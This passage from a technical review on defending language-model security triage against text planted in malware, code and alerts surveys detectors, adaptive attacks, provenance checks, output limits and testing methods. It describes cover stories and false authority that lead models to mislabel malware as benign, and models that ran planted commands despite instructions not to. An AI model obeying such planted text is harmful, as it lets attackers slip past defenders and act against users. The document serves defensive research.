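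Li and colleagues then tested five separate detectors on 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks. The detectors flagged between 11.5% and 87.6% of them. Removing these words lowered the rates by 0.9 to 30.1 percentage points, so the words explained only some of the false positives. Two of the detectors also flagged about 65% of ordinary harmless prompts. These mistakes would be a serious problem in a SOC, where harmless scripts and logs often contain words like "sudo" and "override", and where the most important lines of a file may come last.

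Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeSentinel*, describe a detector for text planted in code. It examines comments, strings, names and code that seems disconnected from the rest of the program:

1. Rules look for known phrases and odd characters.
2. A small language model looks for text that is statistically unusual.
3. The detector replaces some of the remaining passages with neutral ones, one at a time, and measures how much the small model's answer changes.

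CodeSentinel then removes or neutralizes the passages it has flagged before the main model reads the code. Its F1 score averaged 0.80 across six kinds of attack, compared with 0.70 for the best alternative. Its lowest score, 0.66, was on an attack designed to mislead models that audit code, a job much like triage. It cut the attack success rate on three commercial models from 18–27% to 6–8%. Harmless programs still compiled after this treatment, but the share of correct solutions on one benchmark fell by about six percentage points. In triage, removing strings and names could also remove evidence of what a program does.

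The researchers also tried three adaptive attacks, each aimed at a different part of the detector. CodeSentinel's score fell from 0.82 to 0.74, 0.66 and 0.62. The paper calls these figures F1 scores in one place and AUC in another. AUC seems more likely because the starting value matches the AUC reported elsewhere. If so, 0.62 is not far above the 0.5 that guessing would give.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that most of 12 defenses that had looked strong against fixed attacks failed against adaptive ones.

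*PISanitizer* (2025) reports resistance to adaptive attacks. Its method lets a model follow any instructions in the text, then removes the words that most influenced the model, so more effective instructions are easier to find. But a cover story contains no instruction, so the method may not detect it.

A detector's warning is a good reason to keep an item open, but the absence of a warning is poor evidence that the item is safe and, under the one-way rule, would not count towards a benign verdict.

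### Provenance checks and separate votes

Provenance checks, such as validating a signature or looking up a maintenance ticket, can catch false claims that contain no instruction. For Linux programs, which are often unsigned, Choi and colleagues suggest checking where the package came from, its build identifiers and the distributor's records. If a check fails to run, the result should be "not checked", because the model might treat a blank field as a clean result.

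These checks miss attacks in which the claim is true, such as when an intruder uses a stolen certificate or misuses a genuine support tool. They also depend on good records. When Canale removed the list of devices from his simulated company, one detection method raised 64% more false alarms because it could no longer link a person's laptop to their account.

Conventional scanners and behavioral analysis should vote separately from the language model. Suppose a scanner misses 30% of malware, a sandbox 20% and the model 40%, and that their mistakes are independent. If one malicious vote is enough to keep a file open for investigation, the system closes only 2.4% of malware as benign. If two are required, it closes 21%. But the one-vote rule also keeps more harmless files open. If the three wrongly flag 1%, 1% and 5% of harmless files, the one-vote rule keeps about 7% of them open, and the two-vote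 rule about 0.1%.

The language model's and the scanner's mistakes will not be fully independent. The files that Choi and colleagues altered to mislead language models sometimes got past Windows Defender too. Defender also detected none of the study's 40 Linux files before they were altered, so its vote is worthless for that kind of file. If the model's input includes the scanner's result, the system may count that result twice.

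Canale's simulation shows why the votes are still useful. One method relied partly on how unusual a new program was, and its recall for attacks using new malware fell from 70% to 5% when the company installed 300 new harmless programs a day. A classifier that examined the files found 95% of these attacks, with no more than about five false alarms a day. But when the harmless programs came from unfamiliar build tools, the classifier raised between 57 and 539 false alarms a day. In another test, removing the records of what programs did while running reduced recall from 72% to 28%.

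### Limits on the model's answer

The next layer restricts the form of the model's answer. If the model can only choose from a few labels, it can't pass an attacker's text on to the next tool, and software can easily detect an invalid answer. But an attacker can still influence which label the model chooses.

Pandey and Bhujang found the same weakness when they asked GPT-4o mini to recommend a response to attacks. With a bare prompt, false authority led it to advise against action in 34% of cases, and forged structure did so in 39%. Marking the fields and limiting the model to three prewritten recommendations lowered these rates to 20% and 10%, respectively.

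They also suggest requiring the model to cite the fields that support a benign verdict, so that ordinary software can confirm the fields exist. This check would catch invented evidence. In Canale's tests, however, the models never cited an event missing from the alert, but they still closed many of the alerts about real attacks.

A decision policy determines what happens after the model answers. A simple policy for files might contain four rules:

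- If a required check did not run, or the model refused or gave an unusable answer, the file stays open.
- If a scanner, sandbox or detection rule reports a high risk, a person reviews the file whatever the model concludes.
- The model may close a file only if independent evidence supports a benign verdict.
- The model may ask for further checks, but it may not block or delete anything by itself.

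The policy in Canale's pipeline sent most of the detected attacks to analysts regardless of what the model concluded. Checking the risk score before calling the model, instead of afterwards, reduced model calls by 19% and changed no decisions.

Policies often rely on the model's confidence too, which is a weaker safeguard. Canale used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, to measure how well stated confidence matched the facts. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The two Gemini models scored 0.25 and 0.18, so one did no better than always answering 50%.

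A decision policy misses attacks that the rest of the system rates as low-risk, as well as those that never raise an alert.

### Keeping the model away from controls

A model that reads hostile material should not be able to run programs, change settings or use passwords. If planted text then misleads it, the direct result is a wrong verdict, which another layer may correct. These limits should be built into the surrounding software. Telling the model not to act is much weaker protection, because it may ignore the instruction. When Shah told models to investigate without making repairs, Llama 3.3 70B still ran planted commands in 30% of trials.

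In its July 2026 "Friendly Fire" research, the policy institute AI Now showed that untrusted code could make popular AI agents act against the users who had asked them to check it.

Asking a person to approve each action helps less than it may seem. AI Now warns that people under time pressure tend to trust the machine and get used to approving its requests. It advises organizations not to use AI agents in cyber defense at all, which would also rule out many useful triage systems. A model that can only read evidence and return a label avoids the failure shown in "Friendly Fire", although its verdict may still be wrong.

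Some triage models benefit from searching for evidence. In Canale's tests, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite left 47% of attacks open when it could investigate with tools, compared with 30% when it could not, but false alarms rose from 2.7 to 18.7 a day. In AIDA, the design by Tsegai and colleagues, one agent requests evidence and another runs the searches. A more cautious version would have ordinary software accept only approved, read-only searches.

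AIDA also records its evidence and arguments in a log that agents can add to but not alter, which would help a SOC work out later why it missed an attack.

### A sound test

A team needs to test the whole system as well as the model. The test should include harmless items that resemble the malicious ones, such as legitimate security software and maintenance work, to show whether a defense flags everything that looks suspicious.

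The team should run each malicious item with and without the planted text. Suppose a model labels 160 of 200 malicious files as malicious. After the attacker adds text, the model labels 22 of those 160 benign and 18 suspicious, and it refuses or gives an unusable answer for 12. The strict attack success rate, which counts only the files labeled benign, is 14%. The soft rate, which also counts the suspicious files, is 33% if it includes the 12 without a verdict. The team should say whether the system holds those 12 files or lets them through.

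Choi and colleagues also measure how far verdicts fall. A change from malicious to suspicious counts as one step, to unknown as two and to benign as three. If missing verdicts are counted as unknown, the average fall in the example is 0.68 steps. This measure can distinguish models with the same strict rate. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 both had a strict rate of zero on the Windows files, but their average falls were 0.80 and 0.43 steps. These figures have the same uncertain baseline as the study's soft rates.

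For alerts, the team should report both how many alerts about attacks the model closed and how many attacks were left with no open alert. The two numbers can differ greatly, as they did in Canale's pipeline.

The test also needs adaptive attackers with a stated query budget. A result such as "attackers who saw only the label succeeded 5% of the time after one attempt and 20% after 50" is much more informative than "resistant to adaptive attacks". The limit should reflect what a real attacker could do. Someone who uploads files to a public scanner can try many times, but an intruder inside a company may get only one attempt. A comparison group should retry with neutral text to measure how often repeated attempts succeed by luck.

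Small tests can't establish that an attack rarely succeeds. If an attack fails in all of *n* independent trials, its true success rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. Sixty straight failures are compatible with a success rate of 5%, and it takes about 300 to lower that limit to 1%. Some attack types should also be kept out of the data used to tune the defense. When Cheng and colleagues left out one type at a time while setting CodeSentinel's thresholds, its F1 score on the omitted type fell from 0.80 to 0.76 on average, but by about 0.13 for two of the types.

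The team should repeat the test after every update to the model, its instructions or the evidence builder, and compare verdicts file by file, because totals can hide important changes. For example, an old and a new model may each miss 10 of 200 malicious files, but if the two sets don't overlap, the new model misses 10 files that the old one caught. Canale also suggests rerunning simulated attacks every night to catch unexpected changes. A fixed set of attacks is quick enough to run nightly, while adaptive tests take longer and make more sense after an update.

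### What a verdict tells the attacker

People affected by a verdict often need an explanation. A developer whose program is blocked wants to know what to fix, and an employee who reported an email wants to know whether to delete it. But an attacker can also submit malware and use the explanation to learn what the system notices.

Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can see a model's scores from those who see only its final answer. Scores help an attacker because they show whether a change brought the attack closer to success, even when the final answer stays the same. A written explanation can help even more if it identifies which part of a cover story the model judged implausible.

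A system can give analysts the full explanation and outsiders a shorter one based on independent evidence. An honest developer who reads "This program has no valid signature" knows what to fix, while an attacker learns only about something that is hard to fake. Some honest developers will find the short version inadequate, so they also need a way to request a human review.

Query limits slow an attacker down. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 34% chance of succeeding at least once in 8 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. A system can limit submissions from one account and look for groups of nearly identical files. It can also return the stored verdict when someone submits the same file again, so that attackers can't keep resubmitting it until the model makes a mistake. The system should review stored verdicts when new evidence appears.

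Limits on testing against the triage system do little to stop an attacker with many accounts, and they can't stop one who practices elsewhere. The ransomware group whose laboratory Sophos discovered ran security products on its own machines. An attacker can also rent a model that the defender may be using and test a cover story on it. It is much harder for an attacker to practice against the defender's independent evidence, such as a sender's history with the company.

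### Delay, false alarms and staff time

The model adds little delay or expense. In Canale's tests, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite took 0.9 seconds per alert and Gemini 4 took 6.1 seconds, and each call cost less than one cent. In the complete pipeline, Gemini 4 cost about $2 for two simulated days. A small model on the company's own hardware answered much faster, but reserving a processor for it would have cost about $190 over the same period. Sandboxes and human reviews take longer, so a system should use them only for items that faster checks can't settle.

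Test results can mislead readers about how much staff time a system needs. AIDA sent analysts more alerts than the designs it outperformed, but the published rates imply that about 218 of the 230 it sent were real attacks and 12 were false alarms, or 1.2% of the test's harmless alerts. At that rate, a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, 20 of them attacks, would get about 117 false alarms a day. Checking them at ten minutes each would take almost 20 hours of work.

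Acting without human review saves time but stops fewer attacks. In Canale's simulation, software that acted on the model's verdicts contained 17 attacks, typically within 8.9 minutes, and left people with 6 reviews a day. When people reviewed every alert, they contained 32 attacks, typically within 28.7 minutes, but had to do 76 reviews a day. The software also took about 16 actions a day, two of which were against harmless activity. Canale recommends automatic action only where confidence is high and a mistake would do little damage. Isolating one laptop for an hour might qualify, but shutting down a payment system would not.
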